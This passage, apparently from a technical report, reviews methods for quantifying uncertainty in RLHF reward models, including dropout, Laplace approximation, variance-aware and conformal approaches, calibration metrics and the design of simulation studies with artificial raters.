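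Their method is for numerical observations with normal noise, and they exclude classification. For a reward model, an analyst could simulate choices from the fitted probabilities, but the proof doesn't cover this. Independent simulated choices would also leave out the variation between raters. Resampling whole raters keeps that variation but requires complete refits. *A Cheap Bootstrap Method for Fast Inference* (2022) shows how to form intervals from very few refits and applies the method to ensembles of five networks. Using fewer refits requires a larger multiplier, which for a 95% interval is 12.7 with one refit, 2.6 with five and 2.2 with ten.

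### Dropout

Dropout sets randomly chosen units of a network to zero during training, which reduces overfitting. *Monte Carlo dropout* keeps dropout on after training, so it can estimate uncertainty with only one trained model. It scores the same answer many times, each time with different units set to zero, and uses the standard deviation of the scores as the uncertainty.

The spread does not measure how much data there was. If dropout acts on the features φ of a linear reward θᵀφ, removing each with probability p and rescaling the rest to keep the average unchanged, the variance is

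p/(1 − p) × Σ_j θ_j²φ_j².

The number of comparisons does not appear in this formula. With the same weights, raising p from 0.01 to 0.1, the range that *RewardUQ* searched, makes the spread 3.3 times as large. Sluijterman and colleagues object that the dropout rate controls the uncertainty for all inputs, so an analyst cannot adjust the uncertainty separately for well-covered and poorly covered ones.

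*RewardUQ* uses dropout in a language model trained by direct preference optimization. Such a model has an implicit reward, which depends on how much more likely it is to write an answer than it was before this training. The method removes a random set of units just before the model's final layer, and repeats this for 20 random sets.

### The Laplace approximation on the last layer

The *Laplace approximation* starts from the best penalized fit and approximates the loss around it by a quadratic function. In Bayesian terms, this gives the weights a normal distribution centred on the fit, with a covariance equal to the inverse of the curvature matrix H. For a linear reward on top of a frozen network,

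H = Σ P(1 − P)zzᵀ + λI,

where z is the feature difference, λ is the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. The uncertainty of the reward for an answer with features φ is √(φᵀH⁻¹φ).

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) restricts the method to the last layer because the full matrix would be too large to store and might not be positive definite. In the paper's language-model experiment, the last layer has only about 512 parameters. The paper uses the uncertainty to choose which answers to compare next. On a two-dimensional test function, this gave a 44% lower average error over five runs than an established Bayesian method. This result is evidence that the uncertainty helps to choose comparisons, but the experiment does not test whether intervals based on the uncertainty have the right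 coverage.

With a weak penalty, the result is essentially the closed-form interval for a pooled fit and relies on the same assumptions. It also leaves out uncertainty in the features. If developers trained the language model on the same comparisons, the features are adapted to them and the interval tends to be too narrow. A strong penalty adds bias, as in other penalized estimates.

The version in *RewardUQ* leaves out the weights P(1 − P), which saves computation when new comparisons keep arriving. These weights are never larger than 0.25, so when the penalty is negligible, the reported uncertainty is at most half the correct standard error. The interval extends 0.5 times this uncertainty on each side, or at most a quarter of the correct standard error. Even if the features were fixed and the model correct, it would cover the true reward at most about 20% of the time. In the published formulas,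 the penalty also has n times as much weight in the fit as in H, where n is the number of comparisons, so the interval can fail to account for considerable bias. The bounds can still be used to rank answers by uncertainty, but not as 95% intervals.

### Models that output a mean and a variance

Some reward models produce two numbers for each answer, a mean reward r and a standard deviation s. They assume that an answer's appeal varies from one judgement to the next according to a normal distribution, so that

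P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B)/√(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The standard deviation describes disagreement between raters and inconsistency within them. With more data it converges to a positive number instead of zero, so r ± 1.96s is not a confidence interval for the mean reward.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparisons alone do not identify these quantities. As in the Bradley-Terry model, the level of the rewards is undetermined. Here the scale is undetermined too, because multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive number changes no choice probability. For example, means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 give A a 76% chance of winning, as do means of 2 and 0 with standard deviations of 2.

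The ambiguity is larger when raters compare only answers to the same prompt, because the scale can then also differ between prompts. A 55–45 split can mean that the answers are almost equally good or that raters have strong, conflicting reactions to them. Features shared across prompts limit how much the scale can vary, but the result then depends on how the network happens to generalize.

Their solution is to add two *anchors*, which are yes-or-no labels for single answers. One records whether an answer exceeds a low quality threshold τ₁, and the other whether it exceeds a high threshold τ₂. Under the model, the probability of exceeding threshold k is Φ((r − τ_k)/s). If z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals the two probabilities, then

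s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁.

For example, let the thresholds be −1 and 1. If 84% of judgements put an answer above the low threshold and 50% above the high one, then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so s = 2 and r = 1. The thresholds fix both the level and the scale. Two probabilities can always determine two unknowns, so the anchors cannot be used to test whether the normal distribution is right. Raters must also agree on what the thresholds mean.

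Fang and colleagues prove that the errors in the estimated mean and standard deviation shrink like n^(−a/(2a + d)), where n is the number of comparisons or the number of anchored answers, whichever is smaller, a measures the smoothness of the true functions, and d is the number of features. If a is 2 and d is 10, halving the error requires 128 times as much data. A language model has thousands of features, so the theorem is not useful for choosing a sample size. It also does not provide confidence intervals.

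In the experiments, the anchors came from Skywork, an existing reward model, or from two DeepSeek language models acting as judges. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a test set for reward models, after training on two datasets with several raters per comparison. All models started from the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2.

| Model | Trained on MultiPref | Trained on HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
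| Bradley-Terry, trained on vote shares | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| Mean and variance, no anchors | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| With Skywork anchors | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| With DeepSeek-V4-Pro anchors | 78.4% | 79.9% |
| With DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors | 80.4% | 83.8% |

These gains may not come from identifying the variance, because the anchors also transfer knowledge from a strong model. On another test set, PPE-P, two of the three anchored models trained on MultiPref were slightly less accurate than the Bradley-Terry model (56.3% and 58.2%, against 59.3%).

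The source of the anchors also affects what the variance means. Fang and colleagues turned each judge's score into labels by comparing it with two cut-offs, so the labels contain no information about how much people disagree. A simulation with known true values provides better evidence for the method. In it, the model with anchors recovered both the mean and the variance, while models without anchors did not.

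### Conformal prediction intervals

*Conformal prediction* turns the errors of a finished model into prediction intervals. The basic version needs a *calibration set*, which is a set of rated answers that played no part in training:

1. For each of the n calibration answers, compute the distance between its rating and the model's prediction.
2. Sort the distances and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where 1 − α is the nominal level.
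3. For a new answer, report the prediction plus or minus that distance.

With 199 calibration answers and a 90% level, this is the 180th smallest distance. The new answer's error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 180 smallest. This works at any sample size, for any reward model, and without the Bradley-Terry assumption. It requires the new answer and the calibration answers to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. This condition fails if the new answer comes from a language model that has learned to produce unusual answers, or if the rater is new and the calibration ratings came only from familiar raters.

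*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) adapts the interval's width to each answer. Its reward model predicts the quantiles of an answer's ratings, which divide the scale into K bins with equal predicted probability. For each calibration answer, the method finds the smallest m such that the narrowest run of m adjacent bins contains the actual rating. The (1 − α) quantile of these values of m, with the same small correction as above, sets the number of bins in every new interval. With 20 bins, a 90% interval needs 18 of them if the predicted quantiles are accurate, and calibration raises that number if the predictions are overconfident.

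Their first theorem guarantees at least 90% coverage on average over answers. That allows 100% coverage for uncontroversial answers and 80% for an equal number of controversial ones. The second theorem concerns *conditional coverage*, the coverage for each particular answer. It states that, as the calibration set grows, coverage approaches at least 90% for all but a vanishing share of answers, under three assumptions:

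- The calibration answers and new answers are independent draws from the same distribution.
- The learned quantiles converge to the true quantiles of each answer's ratings.
- Each answer's ratings have a distribution with a single peak, so that longer runs of bins contain the shorter ones.

The result depends mostly on the assumption about quantiles, because exact quantiles would give correct intervals without any calibration. The single-peak assumption fails for answers that some raters love and others hate. The proof of the first theorem also assumes that longer runs contain shorter ones, which the theorem doesn't list as a condition. Conditional coverage can fall short by an amount of order ρ^(1/3) + √(log n/n), where ρ reflects the error in the learned quantiles. Ignoring the unknown constants in front of both terms, the second term is 0.03 when n = 10,000, but the first is 0.1 even when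 ρ is only 0.001.

Pan and colleagues describe the target as an unobserved true reward, but they calibrate on observed ratings, so the coverage guarantee applies to a new rating. They then treat the interval's width as a measure of how unreliable the reward model is. But if ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, a 90% interval extends about 33 points on each side even when the model predicts the average rating exactly.

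Their experiments test whether interval width is a useful way to rank answers. They selected the half of the test answers with the narrowest intervals and calculated R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain.

| Dataset | Random half, no uncertainty estimate | Best competing method | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
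| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

Narrow intervals identify answers with more predictable ratings. The results do not include measured coverage. Each method also selects a different half of the answers, so part of the difference in R² may come from how much the selected ratings vary.

Studies of language models used as judges do report coverage. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares nine conformal methods and finds that average coverage rises to the 90% target as the calibration set grows. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), which studies judges that also see images, shows that intervals can have high coverage but be too wide to be informative. On a scale from 1 to 5, three methods reached almost 100% coverage with intervals about 4 points wide, which is the whole scale. Another method produced intervals 2.97 points wide, with 88.0% coverage.

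### Why rewards need stronger assumptions than ratings

A similar method for the probability that a rater prefers A would be useful, because the log-odds of that probability give the reward difference. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) proves that intervals for this probability must be wide if they are to contain the true value at least 95% of the time for every possible distribution of the data. If the true probability is 0.5 for every pair, the average width of these intervals is at least 0.95, however many comparisons there are. If it is 0.73 for every pair, Barber's formula gives a minimum of 0.91. For comparison, the interval from 100 votes on a single pair, 0.63 to 0.81, has a width of 0.18.

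The reason is that each pair appears only once in the data. Votes on different pairs look the same whether every pair has a 73% chance of going to A or 73% of pairs always go to A and the rest always go to B. An interval that is valid in both cases has to allow for probabilities of 0 and 1. The theorem does not apply if the same pair gets repeated votes, or if we assume that similar pairs have similar rewards. A narrow interval for a new pair therefore always depends on such an assumption, whether it comes from a linear formula or from how a network generalizes.

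### What held-out comparisons can and cannot check

Measuring coverage requires the true rewards, but real data contain only choices and ratings. Even if every true reward were known, a single trained model would not be enough, as Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021) show with a simple example in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*. In a model with one unknown slope, the intervals for all inputs are computed from the interval for the slope. If that interval contains the true slope, all the other intervals contain their targets, and otherwise none do. A perfect 95% method therefore has a measured coverage of either 100% or 0% on any one dataset. The errors of a large network are less closely related to each other, but they still come from the same training data.

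Held-out comparisons can check *calibration*, which means that answers with a predicted 70% chance of winning do win about 70% of the time. The *expected calibration error* sorts comparisons into bins by predicted probability and averages the absolute gap between the mean prediction and the observed share of wins. *RewardUQ* adds an *expected bound calibration error* for lower and upper bounds on the probability. For lower bounds, it is

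Σ_B (n_B/n) × max(mean lower bound in B − observed share of wins in B, 0),

where B runs over the bins, n_B is the number of comparisons in a bin and n is the total. *RewardUQ* counts each comparison in both orders, so the error for upper bounds is identical.

If answers with a predicted 90% chance of winning win only 75% of the time, the model is poorly calibrated and its reward differences are too large. One possible cause is training on majority votes. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that a pair whose winner got 51% of the votes then receives the same label as a pair whose winner got 99%, and recommends training on the vote shares instead.

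Good calibration is weaker evidence. A model that predicts 50% for every pair has a calibration error of zero when each comparison counts in both orders. Bounds of 0% and 100% also have an error of zero, and so can bounds with no width. Suppose a model sets its prediction and both bounds to 70% for every pair, but the true probability is 60% for half of the pairs and 80% for the rest. The observed share is 70%, so the bound error is zero, but the bounds contain none of the true probabilities.

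Calibration also does not show whether a model has learned the intended reward. In the 70/30 population from earlier sections, a pooled fit correctly predicts that A wins 52.6% of comparisons, yet the average reward is higher for B.

Collecting about 100 new votes on each of several held-out pairs gives a stronger check. The votes on each pair estimate its pooled reward difference with a standard error of roughly 0.2, which is precise enough to reveal large errors in the model. This check measures one fitted model's errors on those pairs, not the coverage of its confidence intervals.

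### RewardUQ's comparison of methods

*RewardUQ* compares the ensembles of heads and adapters, dropout, and the Laplace approximation. It trains each method on three preference datasets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tests it on RewardBench. The base models are general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The adapters and dropout need more computation, so the paper tests them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

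A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two answers' rewards do not overlap. The *confident-true rate* is the share of all comparisons in which the model is confident and right, and the *confident-false rate* is the share in which it is confident and wrong. Both rates depend on the width of the intervals, which *RewardUQ* sets with fixed multipliers instead of deriving it from a coverage level. The non-overlap rule also does not account for error shared by the two rewards, so a well-measured difference can count as uncertain.

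To rank methods, *RewardUQ* combines the two rates into one score:

CT/(w + 0.2(1 − w)) − CF/((1 − w) + 0.2w),

where CT and CF are the confident-true and confident-false rates and w is the overall accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 comparisons, with 40 of the right predictions and 4 of the wrong ones confident. Its score is 0.40/0.84 − 0.04/0.36 = 0.37. If the intervals had no width, every prediction would be confident and the score would rise to 0.40, although the share of confident predictions that are wrong would increase from 9% to 20%. A higher score therefore does not always mean better uncertainty estimates.

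The Laplace approximation had the highest score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads did better after training on UltraFeedback, the smallest dataset. The size and initialization of the base model mattered more than the choice of method. Starting from a Skywork model raised both accuracy and the confident-true rate, especially for the two methods that keep the language model frozen. The score improved by less and less as models grew, because the confident-false rate fell more slowly than the confident-true rate rose. *RewardUQ* attributes this to overconfidence in larger models.

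According to *RewardUQ*, the calibration error stayed below 0.10 and the bound error below 0.04 in every configuration. A calibration error of 0.10 is not negligible, since a model that predicts 70% when the true share is 60% estimates a reward difference of 0.85 instead of 0.41. The bound error rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter general-purpose model, possibly because of overfitting.

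The Skywork models probably do better because they were trained on additional data, with roughly 100 to 400 times as many comparisons as the datasets in the experiments. When the language model is frozen, those data shape the features, but the intervals from the Laplace approximation and the ensemble of heads both omit the remaining uncertainty about the features.

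## Designing a simulation study of accuracy and coverage

Real preference data do not include the true rewards, so an analyst cannot use them to count how often an interval contains its target. In a simulation study, the analyst chooses the true rewards and the raters' reliabilities, generates choices from them, and computes intervals from the choices alone. The analyst repeats this a few thousand times with fresh data and estimates coverage as the share of intervals that contain the target.

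Simulation can also cover cases that the theorems don't. The theory of the joint model assumes a growing number of independent comparisons and a correct formula for reliability. A simulation can show what happens with only 400 comparisons, or when raters want different things, although each result holds only for the settings that the analyst tried.

### Five decisions to make first

*Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2017) divides the planning of a simulation study into five parts, abbreviated ADEMP: aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands (here called targets), methods and performance measures.

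The aim of a simulation study may be to show that a method works under its own assumptions, or to find out where it fails. The second aim can justify quite unrealistic data.

The data-generating mechanism is the procedure that produces the artificial data. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 articles with simulation studies from the 2015 volume of a medical statistics journal. Of the 97 that generated data from a parametric model, 69 did not base their parameter values on any data. Morris and colleagues recommend varying several factors together instead of one at a time, because factors can interact. For example, having 20 comparisons per rater does not make an ordinary confidence interval less reliable if all raters are alike, but can make it very unreliable if they differ.

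The target is usually a number that the analyst chose when setting up the simulation, but some targets are not set directly. For instance, the limit of a pooled fit depends on the rewards, the reliabilities and the mix of pairs, and often has no formula. In that case, the analyst can fit the model once to a very large simulated dataset and treat the result as the true value.

The study should include serious competing methods and run every method on the same datasets. Each method should use only what an analyst of real data would know. Starting the algorithm at the true reward weights would hide the risk of a bad starting point, and using the true reliabilities in the standard error would leave out the uncertainty from estimating them.

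### Performance measures

Let d be the target, R the number of repetitions and d̂_r the estimate from repetition r. The main measures are:

- *Bias*, the average of d̂_r minus d.
- *Empirical standard error*, the standard deviation of d̂_r across repetitions. A good method reports standard errors that match it on average.
- *Root mean squared error*, the square root of the average of (d̂_r − d)². It combines the first two, because its square is the squared bias plus the squared empirical standard error (apart from a negligible correction).
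- *Coverage*, the share of the R intervals that contain d.
- *Average interval length*.
- *Bias-eliminated coverage*, the share of intervals that contain the average of the estimates instead of d.

Morris and colleagues introduced bias-eliminated coverage to separate two causes of poor coverage. It is close to 95% when the intervals have the right width but the wrong centre, but it is also low when they are too narrow.

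Two cases from earlier sections show the difference. The first is the pooled fit in the 70/30 population, with 400 comparisons from 400 raters. The second is an unbiased estimate from 50 raters who make 20 comparisons each, with a confidence interval that ignores which rater made each comparison. The values below come from the large-sample formulas, and the second case also uses the linear approximation.

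| Measure | Pooled fit, 70/30 population | Interval that ignores raters |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.30 | 0 |
| Empirical standard error | 0.10 | 0.155 |
| Average reported standard error | 0.10 | 0.063 |
| Root mean squared error | 0.32 | 0.155 |
| Average interval length | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Coverage | 14% | 58% |
| Bias-eliminated coverage | 95% | 58% |

The pooled fit needs a different model or a different target, while the second method only needs a better standard error.

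Intervals can have good coverage even when the estimates are biased, if the standard errors are too large. Morris and colleagues simulated clinical trials with 500 patients and analysed them with a survival model that did not fit the data. The estimated treatment effect was off by about 10% of its true value, yet the intervals covered the truth in 96.0% of trials because the reported standard errors were 11.5% too large. Bias-eliminated coverage, the share of intervals that contain the average estimate, was 97.2%, which shows that the intervals were too wide. In larger trials, coverage of the truth would eventually fall because the intervals would narrow while the bias remained.

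A precise but biased method can have a lower root mean squared error than an unbiased one in small datasets and a higher error in large ones, so a study that reports this measure should include several sample sizes.

Judging a method by the coverage of its shortest intervals is also a mistake. Morris and colleagues drew 30,000 samples of 30 normal observations and computed a standard interval for the mean from each. Coverage was 95.0% overall, 91.5% for the third of samples with the smallest standard errors, and 98.0% for the third with the largest. They don't regard this as a defect, since an analyst with one dataset cannot know which third it belongs to.

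### Monte Carlo error

The results of a simulation are estimates too. If coverage is c, the *Monte Carlo error* of its estimate from R repetitions is

√(c(1 − c)/R).

When true coverage is 95%, the Monte Carlo standard error of the coverage estimate is about 0.5 percentage points with 2,000 repetitions and 1 point with 500. An estimate of 94% from 500 repetitions is therefore no evidence of a problem. An analyst needs about 3,900 repetitions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true coverage of 94% from 95%. The standard error is largest when true coverage is 50%, and keeping it to 0.5 points then requires 10,000 repetitions. For bias, the Monte Carlo standard error is the empirical standard error divided by √R, where R is the number of repetitions.

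Of the 100 published simulation studies that Morris and colleagues reviewed, 93 did not mention Monte Carlo error, and only four of the 87 that gave their number of repetitions justified it.

Running all methods on the same datasets makes comparisons more precise. Suppose one interval covers the target in 92% of datasets and a wider interval with the same centre covers it in 95%. With 2,000 shared datasets, the Monte Carlo error of the difference is 0.4 percentage points, because the wider interval contains the target whenever the narrower one does. With 2,000 separate datasets for each method, the error would be 0.8 percentage points.

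Morris and colleagues advise setting the random number generator's seed once, at the start, and storing the generator's state before each repetition. If repetition 1,204 fails, the analyst can then recreate exactly that dataset. Setting a new seed for every repetition can make datasets overlap, and so can running parts of the study in parallel without separate streams of random numbers.

### An example plan

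The following plan first tests confidence intervals for a reward difference when raters share one reward but differ in reliability. It then lets the raters also differ in what they want. It reuses the reward from the beginning of the report, with a weight of 2 per point of accuracy and −0.5 per hundred words of length.

Rater i has the reliability

b_i = 1 + s x_i − 2w_i.

Here x_i is a survey answer coded +1 or −1 with equal probability, and s sets the spread of reliability. w_i is 1 if the rater misread the instructions, as revealed by a check question, and 0 otherwise. With s = 0.4, raters who understood the task have reliabilities of 0.6 and 1.4, and raters who misread the instructions have −1.4 and −0.6.

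Each comparison involves a new pair of answers. Their differences in accuracy and length are independent and normal, with standard deviations of half a point and a hundred words. The plan combines every level of five factors:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Spread of reliability, s | 0, 0.4, 0.8 |
| Share of raters with negative reliability | 0%, 5%, 20% |
| Number of raters | 50, 200, 1,000 |
| Comparisons per rater | 1, 5, 20 |
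| Fitted model | Right, or wrong because raters also value length differently |

In the wrong-model settings, each rater's weight on length comes from a normal distribution with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1. The remaining decisions are:

| Part of the plan | Choice |
|---|---|
| Aim | Find the settings in which nominal 95% intervals fail, and why |
| Target | Reward difference for one fixed pair, averaged over raters before reliability applies |
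| Method 1 | Pooled fit with the ordinary interval |
| Method 2 | Joint model with ψ₀ = 1, x and w as background, and the effective-information interval |
| Method 3 | The same joint fit with a variance grouped by rater |
| Measures | Failed fits, bias, root mean squared error, coverage, bias-eliminated coverage, interval length |

As before, the first answer in the fixed pair is half a point more accurate and a hundred words longer than the second, so the target is 0.5 in every setting. The joint model omits w in settings where no rater has a negative reliability.

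With 2,000 repetitions of each of the 162 settings, the study needs 324,000 datasets. Each dataset needs two fits, since the third method reuses the second method's fit. At a tenth of a second per fit, this takes 18 hours on one processor. Trying ten starting points for each joint fit would raise that to about four days, which is manageable if several processors share the work.

Some results are predictable, and checking them first is a good way to find mistakes in the code:

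- If all raters have reliability 1 and value length equally, the pooled interval should cover the target about 95% of the time once there are a few hundred comparisons. With 1,000, it should extend about 0.20 on each side.
- If 20% of raters have reliability −1 and the rest have 1, the share who prefer the better answer of the fixed pair is 0.8 × 0.622 + 0.2 × 0.378 = 0.573. Those votes alone imply a difference of 0.30 instead of 0.5, so the pooled fit's coverage should collapse as the data grow.
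- If the joint model is right, the second and third methods should nearly agree when there are many raters, because a rater's choices are independent once we know the rater's background.
- If raters value length differently and 50 of them make 20 comparisons each, an interval that ignores raters should cover the target only about three quarters of the time, even without bias. Grouping the variance by rater should widen the interval but leave any bias in place.

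Even if a method's true coverage is exactly 95%, its estimated coverage will differ from 95% by more than 1.96 Monte Carlo standard errors in about eight of 162 settings. One such setting is therefore weak evidence of a coverage problem, and a shortfall that grows steadily as the number of comparisons per rater rises is much stronger evidence.

### Failed fits

Some repetitions will produce no usable interval. Morris and colleagues recommend counting these before looking at any other measure, but only 12 of the 85 articles where convergence was relevant reported it.

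In the example plan, a fit fails if the algorithm does not converge, if an estimate is infinite, if the information matrix has no inverse, or if the joint loss is higher than the pooled loss. The smallest settings will produce many failures. With 50 raters, of whom 5% on average misread the instructions, about 8% of datasets contain no such rater, so the coefficient of w cannot be estimated from them. Another 20% contain exactly one. If that rater made a single comparison, the model can fit the choice perfectly by making the coefficient infinite.

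Leaving failed fits out of the coverage calculation can make a method look better than it is, because fits tend to fail on unusual datasets. Suppose 5% of fits fail and 95% of the remaining intervals contain the target. Coverage over all datasets could then be anywhere from about 90% to 95%, depending on what an analyst would have done when the fit failed.

A better approach is to fix a fallback rule in advance and evaluate the whole procedure. For example, the rule might remove the coefficient of w when fewer than five raters misread the instructions, and use the pooled fit if the joint fit still fails. The measured coverage is then what someone following the rule would get, including the effect of any errors the fallback introduces.

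### The published simulations of the joint model

Liu and colleagues tested their intervals in a small simulation. A prompt is a number s and an answer is a number a, both drawn from normal distributions, and the reward is

r(s, a) = s²a/4 + a²s/2 + as/3.

The rater's background x is also normally distributed, and reliability is b(x) = x + x³/2 + x²/3. The model has three reward weights and two reliability coefficients to estimate. The table shows coverage in 2,000 trials for three numbers of comparisons, with average interval lengths in brackets. The first row gives averages over the parameters, and the other rows give results for the rewards of four particular answers.

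| Target | 200 comparisons | 400 comparisons | 600 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, on average | 95.8% (2.547) | 94.8% (1.636) | 95.2% (1.263) |
| Reward at s = 1/2, a = 1/4 | 94.3% (0.419) | 92.3% (0.275) | 95.1% (0.224) |
| Reward at s = 1/2, a = 1/2 | 91.7% (0.770) | 92.2% (0.511) | 95.3% (0.417) |
| Reward at s = 1, a = 1/4 | 93.2% (0.904) | 92.2% (0.596) | 94.9% (0.488) |
| Reward at s = 1, a = 1/2 | 91.7% (1.688) | 92.3% (1.125) | 95.3% (0.921) |

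Liu and colleagues write that coverage closely matches the nominal level for the parameters and aligns well with it for the rewards, but the rewards match only at 600 comparisons. If true coverage were 95%, the Monte Carlo error would be 0.49 percentage points, so reward coverage at 400 comparisons is more than five Monte Carlo errors too low. At 200 comparisons, coverage for three of the four rewards is 3.7 to 6.8 Monte Carlo errors too low. All four intervals use the same estimated weights, so their agreement does not count as four separate confirmations.

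The first row looks better partly because it averages coverage over five parameters. At 400 comparisons, coverage of 96% for four parameters and 90% for the fifth would also average 94.8%.

The sudden recovery in coverage at 600 comparisons is puzzling because errors in large-sample approximations usually fade gradually. If the shortfall shrank in proportion to the number of comparisons, a gap of 2.7 points at 400 would still be about 1.8 points at 600, but the table shows no gap. One possible explanation is that the algorithm, which began each fit from a random start, sometimes ended at a wrong solution. If this happened in 3% of the fits at 400 comparisons, it alone would lower coverage from 95% to about 92%. Liu and colleagues say only that they chose the numbers of iterations to ensure convergence, and they report no count of failed fits, so we can't tell whether this happened.

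The interval lengths also suggest that 200 comparisons are too few for the large-sample formula. Doubling the data should multiply the length by 0.71. But when the number of comparisons rose from 200 to 400, the reward intervals shrank to about 0.66 of their length and the parameter intervals to 0.64. From 400 to 600, the reward intervals shrank at the expected rate, but the parameter intervals still shrank slightly faster.

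Even at 600 comparisons, the intervals are not very informative. The true rewards of the four answers are 0.07, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.42, and for each answer the average half-width of the interval is larger than the true reward. A typical interval therefore cannot show that the answer is better than a = 0, whose reward is always zero.

The standard errors printed beside the coverage rates don't help readers judge those rates. For the rewards, they range from 0.001 to 0.007, although the binomial formula gives 0.005 to 0.006 for every entry. A standard error of 0.001 would require about 47,500 trials. The printed values are also larger for longer intervals, so they may be standard errors of another quantity, such as the estimated reward.

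### How far those results carry

The simulated population is unusual because half of its raters have negative reliability and tend to prefer the worse answer. Reliability has a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 2.8.

Real raters do not seem to behave like this. Only one of the 1,394 slopes that Raj estimated for PRISM participants was negative after shrinkage. Shrinkage hides some negative slopes, and a slope is not quite a reliability, but neither point could plausibly explain the difference between one rater and half of the sample.

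A pooled fit would also perform very badly on this population. For two answers with a reward difference of 1, the opposing raters almost cancel, and only about 52% of all votes go to the better answer. A pooled fit to those votes would estimate the difference as 0.09. Liu and colleagues describe no pooled fit for comparison, and such a comparison would have favoured the joint model far more than one using a realistic population.

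The simulation otherwise tests the intervals under favourable conditions. Every comparison comes from a new rater, so ignoring raters does no harm. The fitted formula for reliability is exactly right, all raters want the same thing, and the model has only five parameters. Liu and colleagues did not simulate the interval for comparing two answers. Their results support the formula for a single reward when its assumptions hold and there are at least about 600 comparisons, but leave some doubt about smaller datasets.

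### Rank intervals on synthetic raters

In a larger simulation, Fan and colleagues tested their model of smooth preferences over a fixed list of items. They gave each rater a different preference function, with one part linear in the items' features and another made of sine waves. They then centred the scores and capped their absolute value at 1.5. Each rater judged each pair of items with probability 0.8. The table shows the results for 95% rank intervals over 500 repetitions. An interval's length is its highest rank minus its lowest.

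| Items | Raters | Comparisons per rater | Average ranking: coverage (length) | One rater's ranking: coverage (length) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | About 152 | 100% (10.2) | 100% (16.4) |
| 30 | 435 | About 348 | 100% (11.5) | 99.4% (19.1) |
| 40 | 780 | About 624 | 100% (12.4) | 100% (21.7) |

These intervals are conservative because the method derives ranks from intervals that must all hold at once, and because a wrong interval for one difference need not make the rank interval wrong. If an interval never misses in 500 repetitions, its true miss rate is very probably below 0.6%, well under the 5% that the nominal level allows. The intervals are therefore wide. With 20 items the largest possible length is 19, so we learn very little about one rater's ranking from intervals that average 16.4. They become relatively more informative as the list grows, because their length increases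 more slowly than the number of items.

For the score differences themselves, Fan and colleagues show histograms of the standardised errors, which look close to normal. They don't report coverage rates for those intervals, and a histogram can look normal in the middle even when there are too many misses in the tails.

They also drew new true preferences in every repetition, so each result is an average over many populations. Morris and colleagues advise against averaging over true values because good coverage in most populations can hide poor coverage in a few. The rank intervals had too few misses to hide much poor coverage, but the histograms could hide it.

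The amount of data per rater is the main obstacle to applying these results to reward models. Even the smallest setting has 152 comparisons per person, about five times as many as in the PRISM analysis, and many raters judge every pair. The simulated raters also follow the assumed choice model exactly and never make careless mistakes.

### Simulated raters who make mistakes

Researchers who train robots and game-playing agents from comparisons have built more varied artificial raters, which they call teachers. A teacher sees two short clips of behaviour and compares their total rewards. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of standard tests for such methods, and *RIME* (2024), which uses the same teachers, define several kinds:

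- A *stochastic* teacher chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model.
- A *mistake* teacher picks the better clip but reverses the answer with a fixed probability ε.
- An *equal* teacher reports a tie when the two rewards are close.
- A *skip* teacher gives no answer when both clips are poor.
- A *myopic* teacher gives more weight to the end of each clip.

These errors have different effects on a reward model. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) points out that a stochastic teacher errs mainly on close comparisons, while a mistake teacher spoils easy and hard ones alike. Combining the two kinds of error gives

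P(A preferred to B) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(d).

If each vote is reversed with probability ε = 0.1, no answer can win more than 90% of the time. Suppose A's reward exceeds B's by 5 and B's exceeds C's by 5. The votes then imply a difference of 2.14 for each neighbouring pair but only 2.20 for A against C. Under a Bradley-Terry model, the difference between A and C would be the sum of the other two, 4.28. No reliability, positive or negative, can produce this pattern, so random reversals are a useful way to make the fitted model wrong in a simulation.

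Ties and skipped questions need to be handled separately. An equal teacher reports a tie for a pair with a reward difference of 0.3, although a Bradley-Terry rater would prefer the better answer 57% of the time. Counting ties as half a win for each answer therefore makes the fit understate small differences. Skipping pairs of poor answers leaves little data about those answers, so their intervals should be wider, but it does not by itself distort the remaining choices.

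According to the review *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), two leading methods did well in *B-Pref*'s tests only when the teacher made no errors, and they got much worse as the teacher's choices became more random. The tests measured how well the trained agents performed, not the coverage of any interval, but they show that results with perfect raters can be a poor guide to results with raters who make errors.

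### Are simulated raters realistic?

Matching simulated raters' error rates to those of people can make the raters more realistic. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 raters. It drew each rater's reliability from the range 0.1 to 10 and the probability of a reversed answer from the range 0 to 0.2, and gave raters a slight tendency to favour the end of a clip. Most of the error rates lay between 15% and 40%, close to the 12% to 37% that an earlier study had found for people.

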